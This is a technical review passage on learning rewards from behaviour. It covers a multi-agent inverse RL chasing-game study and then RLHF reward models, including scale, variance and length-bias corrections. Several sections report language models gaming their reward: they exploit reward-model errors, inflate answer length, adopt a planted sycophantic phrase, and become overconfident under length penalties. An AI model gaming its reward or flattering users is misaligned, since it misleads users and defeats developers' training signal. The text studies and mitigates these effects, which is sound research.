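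| 20% | BIRL | 0.12 | 68.5% | 33.0% |
| 20% | DIRL | 0.11 | 200.1% | 40.9% |

(The paper's text gives 0.65 for the 10 per cent case, where its table has 0.68. Nothing below depends on the difference.)

For comparison, random predators lose about 102 per cent and random prey about 27 per cent, based on the returns quoted earlier. The new method's predators lose roughly a tenth as much as random predators, and its prey lose between a sixth and a third as much as random prey. The prey from both rival methods did worse than random prey, and DIRL's predators did worse than random predators at two of the three error rates, which usually means that a policy has learned to go to the wrong places.

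Performance fell only a little as the demonstrators' errors became more frequent, which fits Wang and Klabjan's claim that the algorithm works regardless of how good the demonstrations are, at least up to an error rate of 20 per cent. The spread of the learned reward, however, shrank as errors increased, even though the target variance in φ was 5 in all three cases. As Wang and Klabjan point out, this does little harm to the policies, but the size of these rewards is not a reliable measure of how much the players care.

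### Did the prior produce the answer?

φ already favours rewards that fall with distance, and the true reward falls with distance. Wang and Klabjan saw the problem and replied that if the prior were doing the work, the learned reward should have been decent from the start of training. They therefore looked at how the policies played at iteration 20,000, when the policies were already close to an equilibrium for the current reward but the reward itself had barely begun to learn. At that point the prey were heading for two diagonally opposite corners and staying there, while the predators settled on the diagonal between them. By the end of training the predators were pursuing the prey in a coordinated way and the prey were running. They concluded that the demonstrations, and not φ, had produced the result.

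The early behaviour is what optimising the average distance D̄ would produce. On this grid, the distances from any cell to two opposite corners add up to 8. Once the prey are in those corners, D̄ is 4 wherever the predators stand, so the predators have no reason to move. The predators can also keep D̄ from exceeding 4 by standing at two points that mirror each other across the centre, so neither side can do better than 4. Under the true reward, one predator should instead walk into each corner, bringing the crucial distance to zero.

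The early policies in the snapshot are close to what a run with no demonstrations would have given. By iteration 20,000 the algorithm had made at most 400 reward updates with the demonstrations, after a 5,000-iteration warm-up on φ. Wang and Klabjan also played these policies in the true game, where they fell much further short of equilibrium play than the final policies did. This is convincing evidence about play. The predators learned to split up from the demonstrations, and could not have learned it from φ.

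Wang and Klabjan treat the correlation of 0.65 to 0.68 as a sign that the network learned how the reward depends on the true distance D. It would support that only if it were higher than the correlation φ gives by itself, and they report neither φ's own correlation nor the result of a run without φ.

A small version of the game shows how high the starting point could be. Put the two predators and two prey on a line of three cells, with all 3⁴ = 81 arrangements equally likely. Averaged over the 81 arrangements, D̄ is 72/81, D is 64/81, and their product is 70/81. This gives

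- a variance of 972/6561 for D̄,
- a variance of 2708/6561 for D, and
- a covariance of 70/81 − (72/81)(64/81) = 1062/6561.

The correlation between the two distances is 1062/√(972 × 2708), or 0.65. The reward that scores highest under φ decreases linearly as D̄ rises, so in this small game it would have a correlation of 0.65 with the true reward before any moves were observed.

The toy example matches the published figure only by coincidence. The same calculation gives 0.52 on a line of two cells. On the real 5×5 grid, with all 390,625 states equally likely, the variance is 0.832 for D̄ and 1.550 for D, and their covariance is 0.838. This gives a correlation of 0.74, which is higher than any in the table.

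The comparison is exact only if Wang and Klabjan measured their correlations over equally likely states. Over the positions that skilled players reach, the correlation for φ alone could be higher or lower. But there is no good reason to assume it was low. The premise of their argument, that a strong prior would have given a decent reward from the start, may well have been true by their own measure of success.

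A reward can have the higher correlation and still lead to worse play. Correlation over all states mostly reflects the broad trend that spread-out positions are bad for the predators. But a player choosing a move compares positions one step apart, where the two distances can disagree completely. With the prey in opposite corners, every step a predator takes leaves D̄ unchanged, while a step towards the unguarded corner can reduce D. These positions are a small share of the grid, but good players spend much of the game in positions where such differences determine the next move. The policy losses are therefore the better evidence in this study, and the correlation adds almost nothing to them.

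### What the rivals' failure shows

BIRL and DIRL had the same φ, but their correlations were at most 0.31, so φ alone isn't enough to produce a reward like the true one. Their low scores show that a poorly suited fitting term can move the reward far from the one φ favors.

This does not show that Wang and Klabjan's fitting term improved the correlation, because a method can beat its rivals in that column just by lowering the prior's score less than they do. A fourth method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the reward that is best under φ would score 0.74, measured over equally likely states, and beat all three. The policy losses are again more useful, because they would penalise the fourth method for sending its prey to the corners and leaving its predators standing on the diagonal.

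The competing methods also differed from the versions their inventors had proposed. The original BIRL solves one quadratic programme, which would need about 19.5 million constraints for the chasing game. Wang and Klabjan instead sampled a few constraints at a time and penalised violations, with the same fixed weight for every constraint. They also had to train a model of the demonstrators' values. Because they replaced the covariance matrix with φ, BIRL lacked the component that had made the largest difference in soccer. The full matrix would have been far too large to store, but a rule linking similar states need not be written out in full, and the experiment did not test BIRL with one.

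DIRL normally compares the demonstrators with many other policies. Wang and Klabjan stopped after ten rounds to keep the running time manageable, but DIRL still took more than three times as long as the other methods. They suggest that the number of comparison policies is probably critical to its success. The results therefore show only that these adaptations did poorly in this game with this much computing time, not that the original ideas fail when players make mistakes.

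Wang and Klabjan trained BIRL in two phases and found that its performance deteriorated drastically unless φ was present in both. This is close to a test of φ, and it shows that φ matters to at least one method. But φ has three terms, and the one that keeps the variance near 5 would be enough to explain the result, since without it the reward can shrink to zero. It remains unknown whether the term for covariance with distance helped any of the methods. It may have been a misleading hint that the algorithm never needed and the demonstrations overcame, or it may have brought the search close enough to the right answer for the demonstrations to lead it the rest of the way. A run without the covariance term but with the other two would distinguish these possibilities.

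### How far the result carries

All the evidence comes from one game with simulated demonstrators, whose only errors were random. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bergerson, 2021), a review of methods for learning rewards from several agents, distinguishes random noise from biases and mental shortcuts, which push decisions the same way each time. In the chasing game, a deflected predator is as likely to turn left as right, so its errors tend to cancel out over thousands of games. If both predators habitually chased the nearer prey, their errors would all point in one direction, and a reward that makes the habit sensible would reduce the performance gap more than the true reward does.

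The noise also didn't depend on the stakes, so a player was as likely to slip when it mattered as when it didn't. A softmax agent slips less often when a mistake would lose it more reward. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) applies this idea to zero-sum games, using a quantal response equilibrium in which each side responds to the other with softmax choices. It derives conditions under which the payoffs can be identified from play and constructs confidence sets for them. An analyst who applied that model to the chasing game's demonstrators would misread some of their slips as signs that the moves lost little reward. Wang and Klabjan's objective avoids this error because it doesn't model how mistakes arise, but for the same reason it can't be used to infer anything from their frequency.

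The policies also faced an easier test than those in the soccer experiments, where a player used the learned reward in games with different rules for losing the ball. Wang and Klabjan tested their policies in the original game, against equilibrium opponents. The main reason to learn a reward and not just a policy is that the reward should still be useful when circumstances change, and their results don't address that. They could have tested this with a larger grid or a third predator.

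*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, October 2026) gives a further reason to want such a test. It studies a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds with softmax choices. The leader wants to learn the follower's reward in order to choose a better policy. The paper proves that in some games, however long the leader watches the follower respond to one fixed policy, no method can guarantee, with probability above one half, that the leader's resulting loss will fall below a certain positive amount.

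A made-up example shows why. A ranger patrols the north of a park on half the days and the south on the other half, and a poacher decides each day whether to enter without knowing where the ranger will be. Entering might be worth 2 to the poacher on north days and 0 on south days, or it might be worth 1 on both. The average is 1 either way, so the poacher behaves the same in both cases. If the ranger starts patrolling only the north, entering is worth 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a ranger who has guessed the wrong case may choose a bad patrol. Bergerault and colleagues solve this by having the leader, here the ranger, deliberately vary its policy to see how the follower, here the poacher, reacts. With K observations, the leader's loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate in general.

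The theorem covers single-round games, so it does not apply directly to the chasing game. The concern is still relevant because all of the chasing game's demonstrations come from one pair of policies with random slips added. These demonstrations show how the prey respond to well-organised predators, but little about how they would respond to a different style of pursuit.

There is no known published replication of the chasing experiment, and no known later study uses its φ. Two later works mention the method or the paper but don't test the regulariser. Bergerson describes the method as one way to handle imperfect players, alongside approaches that model how many steps ahead each player reasons. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which jointly infers players' rewards and how rational they are, lists the paper in its references.

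Later methods have mostly used other approaches. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) fits a reward by a form of maximum likelihood and reports rewards that are "highly correlated" with the true ones. As in the chasing game, that correlation needs to be compared with the one the method's own assumptions would give without any data. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring rewards from recorded social behaviour, claims less. It looks for one representative reward per agent, acknowledges that others would fit, and checks only whether the reward makes the observed actions more likely than the alternatives. The chasing game supports a similarly limited claim. Wang and Klabjan found a reward that leads to good play in the game they observed, but the published figures don't establish how closely it resembles the reward they had hidden.

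## The same constraints in reward models trained on human preferences

Developers of language models use constraints similar to all three terms in the chasing game's φ. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns from the comparisons to score answers. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score well. Comparisons, much like behaviour, don't determine the level or scale of the scores, so developers fix them with a mean and a variance. They also control how the scores vary with a known feature, usually the length of the answer. The chasing game's penalty encouraged a link between reward and feature, whereas developers of language models usually want to remove one.

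### What comparisons leave open

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If r(x,y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)])).

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this model to train simulated robots and game-playing agents from people's choices between short video clips. The paper compares it to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result, so adding 100 points to every rating leaves the predictions unchanged.

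Reward model scores for text are less constrained than chess ratings, because nobody compares answers to different prompts. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) points out that one can therefore add a different constant C(x) to the scores for each prompt x without changing the predicted preferences. This is the simplest form of potential shaping. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) notes that a whole answer counts as a single step with nothing after it, so shaping can only shift all the scores for a prompt by the same amount.

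As with a softmax agent, the scale comes from the assumed noise in the choices. Under this formula, an 80 per cent majority implies a reward gap of ln 4, or 1.39. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that people choose at random 10 per cent of the time, because raters make some mistakes however large the gap is. Random choices then account for 5 of the 80 percentage points, and the first answer wins 75 of the remaining 90, so the odds are 5 to 1 and the gap is ln 5, or 1.61. A 95 per cent majority would imply an infinite gap under their assumption, but only 2.94 under the plain formula.

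### Fixing the level and the scale

Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to mean zero and a constant standard deviation, since the comparisons did not determine the rewards' overall level. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), repeated the rescaling every 100,000 steps with a standard deviation of 0.05. The researchers chose that value by experiment, because the learning algorithm was very sensitive to the scale of the reward.

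Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave zero a meaning. They shifted their reward model so that human-written reference summaries scored zero on average, which makes a positive score better than the average reference. This still fixes only one constant for the whole dataset. To fix one for each prompt, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison:

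η (r(x,y₁) + r(x,y₂))².

With two answers to a prompt, the penalty doesn't conflict with the fit, because moving both scores by the same amount can bring their sum to zero without changing the gap between them. With more answers, the penalty also affects the gaps. If people compare all pairs of n answers, the squared sums add up to (n − 2)Σr² + (Σr)², and the first term pulls every score towards zero. This is one reason to keep η small.

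Suppose a reward model scores answer A at 3.0 and answer B at 1.6. The table shows how centring and rescaling the scores affects the predicted human preference and a language model trained on them. The language model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and its training objective subtracts a penalty, with weight β = 0.5, for drifting from that starting point. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score.

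| | Score of A | Score of B | People who prefer A | Trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 1.6 | 80% | 94% |
| Centred | 0.7 | −0.7 | 80% | 94% |
| Centred, with standard deviation 1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 88% | 98% |

Centring changes neither percentage, but it changes the sign of B's score, which matters to anyone who keeps only answers with positive scores. Rescaling makes the predictions of human choices less accurate, as it did for the softmax agent. It also makes the trained model more extreme, although raising β from 0.5 to 0.71 would undo this second effect.

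The constant is harmless because the language model receives one score for each complete answer. If it received a positive constant for every word, it could increase its total score by writing longer answers, just as an agent in the corridor could increase its total reward by delaying its exit.

Centring also matters when a developer combines scores from several reward models. Suppose a second model scores A at −1.0 and B at 0.2, and a cautious developer gives each answer the lower of its two scores. Without centring, both lower scores come from the second model, so B wins and the first model has no influence. After centring, the second model's scores are −0.6 for A and 0.6 for B. The lower scores are then −0.6 for A and −0.7 for B, so A wins. Eisenstein and colleagues introduced their penalty because minimums and medians are meaningless when each model's scores include a different constant.

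Centring is still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting the average score of the language model's own answers to stabilise training, and describes a setting in the TRL software library that penalises reward models whose mean score is not zero.

### Reward variance and learning speed

A language model learns by making answers with above-average scores more likely. If all the answers it is likely to give score about the same, it has little to learn from, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this in terms of reward variance, the variance of the scores over the language model's answers to one prompt. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance over prompts. Cutting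 V to an eighth therefore doubles this lower bound.

An experiment tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using an existing high-quality reward model as the "true" reward. Five new reward models were trained on different mixtures of comparisons, and a sixth was made by compressing the true scores without changing their order. All the rewards had the same overall scale. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but its reward variance was 0.111, against 0.314 to 0.630 for the others, and training on it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models did.

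After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard set of answers. Only six reward models were compared, and the negative correlation is partly due to the deliberately slow one, but the average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain than either alone, at 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of only 0.256. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall, as the language model began to exploit their errors.

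High variance does not make up for a bad ranking. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise as much. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts the scores of each prompt's sampled answers to raise their variance and concludes that training will be faster. Razin and colleagues' theorem only partly supports this conclusion. It gives a minimum training time, which higher variance lowers, but training may still take much longer than the minimum.

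Fixing the variance over a whole dataset, as the early methods did, does not guarantee variance within each prompt. Suppose the two answers to one prompt score 10.7 and 9.3, and the two answers to another score −9.3 and −10.7. The overall standard deviation is 10.02, and nearly all of it comes from the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. Rescaling it to 1 shrinks the gap between the answers to each prompt from 1.4 to 0.14. If the developer centres each prompt's scores first, the same rescaling gives a gap of 2.

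### Separating quality from length

People often prefer longer answers, and reward models learn this preference. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between length and score across 4,000 answers from one language model. Training a language model on these rewards then amplifies the preference. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on one benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words). A version that rescaled the reward to discourage padding reached comparable or better quality with 1,178 tokens, so most of the extra length was unnecessary.

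The simplest remedy subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. *ODIN* instead changes the reward model, which gets two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length. Their sum has to predict people's choices, and an additional loss,

|corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length),

pushes the first correlation towards zero and the second towards one. The absolute value makes zero the target. A further term keeps the two heads' weight vectors at right angles. Setting the quality head's weights to zero would satisfy its part of these losses, which is the all-zero reward again, so the method fixes the size of the weights. The developer then discards the length head and trains the language model on the quality score alone.

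Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained this reward model on 22,065 human comparisons. The correlation between its quality score and length was −0.03, and its accuracy in predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent. GPT-4 rated language models trained with it above others whose answers had the same average length, except at very short lengths. Eight students compared answers of similar length and preferred those produced with this method to those produced with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

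The reward model still favoured longer answers despite a correlation near zero. People had preferred the longer answer in 66 per cent of the test pairs. *ODIN* predicted the human choice in 82.4 per cent of those pairs, but in only 45.4 per cent of the pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer. It therefore chose the longer answer about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the ordinary reward model.

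The unknown constants help explain how this can happen. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words and another has answers of 300 and 400 words, and for each prompt the shorter answer scores −1 and the longer one 1. Across all four answers, score and length have a correlation of 0.45. Adding 0.5 to both scores for the first prompt and subtracting 0.5 from both for the second reduces the correlation to zero, but the model still prefers the longer answer to each prompt by the same margin. The loss in *ODIN* allows this because it computes the correlation across a batch, separately for preferred and rejected answers, and so mostly compares answers to different prompts.

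Lamparth and colleagues found a related failure in a published correction, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024). The correction uses a batch of scored answers to estimate how scores depend on length, then removes the trend without retraining. Across five reward models, it cut the average size of the overall correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on one set of prompts. Within prompts, however, all four modern reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was larger than before. A developer can avoid the problem by subtracting each prompt's average from both score and length before measuring the relation, because the constants then cancel.

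### When length is a sign of quality

A longer answer may be better because it contains more, but forcing the correlation between length and reward to zero treats all of length's influence as error. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, people's preference for their model's summaries over human-written ones fell by about 5 per cent. People still preferred the model's summaries about 65 per cent of the time, so length explained only a small part of the preference.

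In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) measured this downside on human comparisons of answers to questions. They divided the test pairs into length-sensitive and length-neutral ones by the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. Their method, ALBM, keeps the two heads and adds a third, which uses the prompt to set the weight of the length score.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors, length-sensitive pairs | Errors, length-neutral pairs |
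|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length-balanced training data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Both earlier remedies more than doubled the errors on length-sensitive pairs. ALBM has the correlation with length closest to zero and also the highest accuracy, so a reward model can have a low overall correlation with length without discarding it. Against language models trained on the ordinary reward model, those trained on ODIN's scores won 28 per cent of comparisons and lost 31 per cent, while those trained on ALBM's won 37 per cent and lost 28 per cent.

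These results probably overstate the harm of correcting for length. Accuracy here means agreement with people who may have given too much credit for length, so a reward model that corrects their bias should agree with them less often. Sorting the pairs by answer length rather than by what each question required does not separate justified preferences for length from unjustified ones. GPT-4o, another language model, judged the final comparison and may share the bias. This would favour ALBM, whose answers averaged 228 tokens to ODIN's 206.

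Correcting a reward model's preference for long answers too strongly can also reverse it. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using correct answers of about 170 words, the same answers padded to about 480, and wrong answers of about 180. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, favoured shorter answers and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found the direction in each network's internal activity that separated padded from concise answers. Removing it reduced both biases without making the models less accurate on concise answers. The technique did not work well for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or for a preference for particular language models' styles.

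Causal methods try to remove only the part of the relation that is unrelated to quality. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort answers into bins by length and penalise differences between the bins in the whole distribution of scores, which also catches relations that a correlation misses. They tried an unconditional version, which compares all answers, so long answers have to lose their advantage even if they really are better on average. They also tried a conditional version, which compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers and rejected ones only with other rejected ones. This leaves room for a genuine difference between the two groups.

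The sycophancy test used a false clue. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred answer in 80 per cent of the training pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20 per cent. After training with an ordinary reward model, the language model used the phrase in all 50 of its sampled answers for 92.7 per cent of the test prompts. The unconditional version of the method reduced this to 62.6 per cent, and the conditional version to 19.8 per cent. But the conditional version did worst in a test on film reviews, where each planted clue was a topic such as music or acting. Its accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic averaged about 58 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the ordinary reward model and 88 per cent for the unconditional version.

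A planted phrase is easier to handle than length, because the experimenter knows that it carries no information about quality. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.468 between score and length after its correction, the lowest of the methods it compared. We can't tell from this number alone how much of the remaining correlation is bias. The direction of the relation between score and length also varies. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that existing reward models clearly penalised longer answers to mathematics problems.

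Better data can separate the two influences more directly. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) rewrite answers to change either their length or their meaning while keeping the other fixed. Suppose the reward model scores a long answer A above a shorter answer B. If it scores B higher in more than half of the comparisons with rewritten versions, Kim and colleagues conclude that length caused the original ranking, and they retrain the model to score B above a version of A cut to B's length. This depends on the rewriting leaving out nothing of value and on the reward model ranking answers correctly once their lengths match.

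Ties offer similar information. If people rate a long and a short answer equally, the extra words probably added nothing. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) selects the ties that do most to reduce a model's reliance on such features. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a second network to reconstruct the intent of the prompt from the answer. They use this network's error, rather than length, to steer the reward model towards answers that address the prompt. The network picked the shorter and less sycophantic of the candidate answers with 87.7 per cent accuracy.

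### When another feature takes the place of length

Length is also related to other features that reward models favour, such as confidence. *One Bias After Another* found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. Hedges also add words, so a length penalty further trains the language model to leave them out.

Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with a penalty for each token, at three strengths including zero, with four runs at each. Between no penalty and the strongest one, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their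 pre-training levels, so the penalty caused the changes. They describe this as pressure moving from length to confidence, but some of the lost accuracy could also be because shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or removes too much, even if the tester knows the true reward. The outcome depends on the answers a language model learns to write under the corrected reward, and these can differ greatly between models. A developer therefore has to train on the reward with and without the correction, then compare the resulting answers on true quality and on other features that might have changed. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections. Twelve reported improved quality in the trained model's own answers but not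 the necessary measurements of other features, and none of the 30 provided enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than moved.

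## When no trusted feature exists: other ways to choose among rewards

Distance and length are easy to measure, but an analyst often has no feature whose relationship to the reward they trust. They may still know that the reward is simple, that some way of behaving is bad, or that the task involves steady progress. They can use any of these beliefs to choose a reward from the feasible set, and in the three-cell corridor, the choice depends on which belief they use. For comparison, the distance penalty gives (1, 0, −1) in the corridor, which sends the agent to cell 1 when someone blocks the goal.

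### Simple rewards

Ng and Russell's penalty on Σ|R(s)| reflects an assumption that the agent cares about few states. The strictest version penalises the number of non-zero entries. In the corridor, two kinds of reward with a single non-zero entry fit the agent that always heads for cell 0. Under (1, 0, 0) it likes cell 0, and under (0, 0, −1) it dislikes cell 2. With the goal shut, an agent in cell 2 is indifferent under the first reward and goes to cell 1 under the second. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't distinguish liking the destination from disliking the starting point, although the second reward fits only because it makes cells 0 and 1 equally good. The count also depends on where zero is set. Adding 1 to every entry turns (1, 0, 0) into (2, 1, 1), which has no zeros but predicts the same behaviour in a task that never ends.

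Counting changes over time avoids the second problem, since a constant added throughout cancels out. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study softmax agents with a deadline T, whose reward may differ at every step. The rewards that fit are

r_t(s,a) = log π_t(a|s) + ν_t(s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s′)], with ν_T = 0.

The analyst can choose a new function ν_t at every step, so the inferred reward could change at every step even if the agent's actual reward never does. Shehab and colleagues look for the reward that fits the behaviour with the fewest switches, meaning steps where r_{t+1} differs from r_t.

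Problems of this kind are usually intractable, but here a simple procedure is exact. It starts at the deadline and extends a window backwards for as long as one fixed reward can explain every policy in the window, which only requires solving linear equations. When that fails, it starts a new window. One might worry that a different choice of reward in a later window would have allowed a longer earlier one. It can't, because of potential shaping. If a fixed reward explains a window for one set of values at its end, adding c(s) − γE[c(s′)] at every step gives another fixed reward that explains it for any other set. (The published proof changes only the last step's reward, which would break the constancy, but this argument repairs it.)

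Assuming that the reward switches only a few times removes much of the freedom to shape it. On the last step there is no future reward, so the agent's choices reflect only differences in immediate reward. One step earlier, they depend on both immediate and future reward. Holding the reward fixed across both steps separates the two, much as a second agent with a different discount factor did in Cao and colleagues' experiment. But the theorem only guarantees finding the reward with the fewest switches, which is not the true one if, for example, the agent's aims drift gradually.

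Shehab and colleagues tested the method on a 5×5 grid with 50 time steps and five random switches. It found all five switches in each of ten trials when given the exact policy, but needed 8 million trajectories to do the same from recorded behaviour. It found an average of 3.5 switches with 1 million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000.

The method allows for sampling error by accepting any reward that fits within a tolerance, so it can miss small switches. If visits are spread evenly over the 25 cells and an action has probability 0.2, the tolerance on its log-probability is about 0.14 at 200,000 trajectories and 0.02 at 8 million. The smallest switches in the test changed no reward by more than 0.1. Finding few switches in limited data is therefore weak evidence that the agent's aims were stable.

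A second version assumes that the rewards at all time steps are weighted sums of the same few unknown features, with weights that change over time. If each time step's reward is a column of a matrix, the number of features needed is the matrix's rank. Minimising the rank is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values instead. This sum is a substitute for the rank, much as Σ|R(s)| is a substitute for the number of non-zero entries.

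In their test, the agent's interest in a home cell and a water cell varied over time. The recovered features looked right, but Shehab and colleagues had first aligned them with the true ones, because many sets of features span the same rewards. A transfer test gives better evidence. They computed policies from the recovered rewards in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with cells that are hard to leave, and measured how well these policies predicted an agent with the true reward. Numbers closer to zero mean better predictions.

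| Source of the policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy, reused unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Rewards from a random-walk model of the weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| A single unchanging reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The low-rank reward came close to the true one in both grids. The fixed reward had the true features but could not represent changing aims, and it did worse than reusing the old policy. This is one small task whose true reward has exactly the structure the prior assumes, so the result shows that the prior helps when it is correct.

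### A policy known to be worse

People can often identify bad behaviour even when they can't say what is good. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, by Kim and colleagues, uses this to choose a reward. Each demonstrator k has a declared bound ε_k on how far their return falls short of the best possible, and a reward is feasible if every demonstrator's shortfall under it is within their bound. The method picks the feasible reward that maximises the demonstrators' average return minus the return of a baseline policy. The baseline should be substantially worse than the demonstrators, and random behaviour will do if no better baseline is available.

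A policy's return is the sum of the rewards weighted by how often it collects them, with later visits discounted. The rule therefore raises the reward wherever the demonstrators spend more time than the baseline. In the corridor, an agent that starts in cell 2 and heads for the goal has discounted visit shares of 0.81, 0.09 and 0.10 in cells 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the reward depends only on the cell. If the rewards must be non-negative and sum to one, as Kim and colleagues require, the rule puts all the reward on the cell with the largest excess, meaning the demonstrators' visit share minus the baseline's. That gives (1, 0, 0) for each of the three baselines below. If the mean must be 0 and the variance 2/3 instead, the reward is proportional to the excess, so it depends on the choice of baseline.

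| Baseline, starting in cell 2 | Selected reward | From cell 2, with cell 0 blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in cell 2 | (0.94, 0.10, −1.05) | moves to cell 1 |
| Moves at random | (1.15, −0.58, −0.57) | stays in cell 2, by a tiny margin |
| Walks to cell 1 and waits | (1, −1, 0) | stays in cell 2 |

All three baselines are worse than the demonstrator, and all three rewards fit its behaviour, but only the first reward resembles the one selected by distance. An analyst who calls waiting in cell 1 bad is in effect saying that cell 1 is bad, and the rule treats that as true.

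Kim and colleagues prove two limits on how far truly optimal behaviour can fall short under any reward in the feasible set, provided that the declared bounds are correct. The first limit is small if the bounds are tight and some mixture of the demonstrators visits states about as often as an optimal agent would. The second doesn't require a nearly optimal demonstrator, but the demonstrators must be varied enough that any reward which makes optimal behaviour look bad violates at least one demonstrator's bound.

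Neither guarantee distinguishes the true reward from a constant one, under which every behaviour has zero shortfall. Their grid experiment used the same shortfall as its score, so a constant reward would have scored a perfect zero. The return gap to the baseline keeps the method from returning a constant reward, but a low score alone doesn't show that the method recovered the true reward.

The grid had 400 cells and 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew how to use only some of the portals. When each demonstrator knew one portal and no two knew the same one, going from one demonstrator to twenty cut the shortfall from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, which fits one softmax model to all the data, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method learned to reward the detours that most demonstrators took.

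Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model to score chains of calls to arithmetic tools. Each of five demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. With all five demonstrators, the new method ranked the optimal answer above a nearly optimal one 75 per cent of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent that a constant score would get.

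The baseline contributed a lot to this result because it wrote the placeholder "unknown" for every tool. On the first line of an answer, one demonstrator in five makes the correct call and four write the placeholder. Subtracting the baseline leaves +0.2 on the correct call and −0.2 on the placeholder, so the correct call gets the higher reward even though most demonstrators got it wrong. This is a legitimate use of prior knowledge, but the baseline made the same mistake as the demonstrators. A base model with different faults would give a less direct hint.

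Two optional constraints narrow the set further. If the analyst knows that one demonstrator outperforms another by some amount, the reward must give at least that difference between them. The analyst can also require every action that no demonstrator took to be worse than the best available action by a margin δ. A policy that spends a share m of its time on such actions then falls short by at least δm minus the smallest ε_k. But this second constraint treats unfamiliar actions as bad, and in the portal grid the best actions included portals that none of the first few demonstrators knew about.

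### Progress along a demonstration

In some tasks, such as pouring water or folding a towel, a robot should be closer to finishing at the end of a demonstration than at the start, even if nobody can write down a measure of progress. In 2016, Finn, Levine and Abbeel built this idea into guided cost learning, a method that fits a neural-network cost (a reward with its sign reversed) to robot demonstrations. They used two penalty terms. The first penalizes abrupt changes in the rate at which the cost changes from step to step. The second, meant for tasks that the robot does once and finishes, penalizes increases in the cost during a demonstration.

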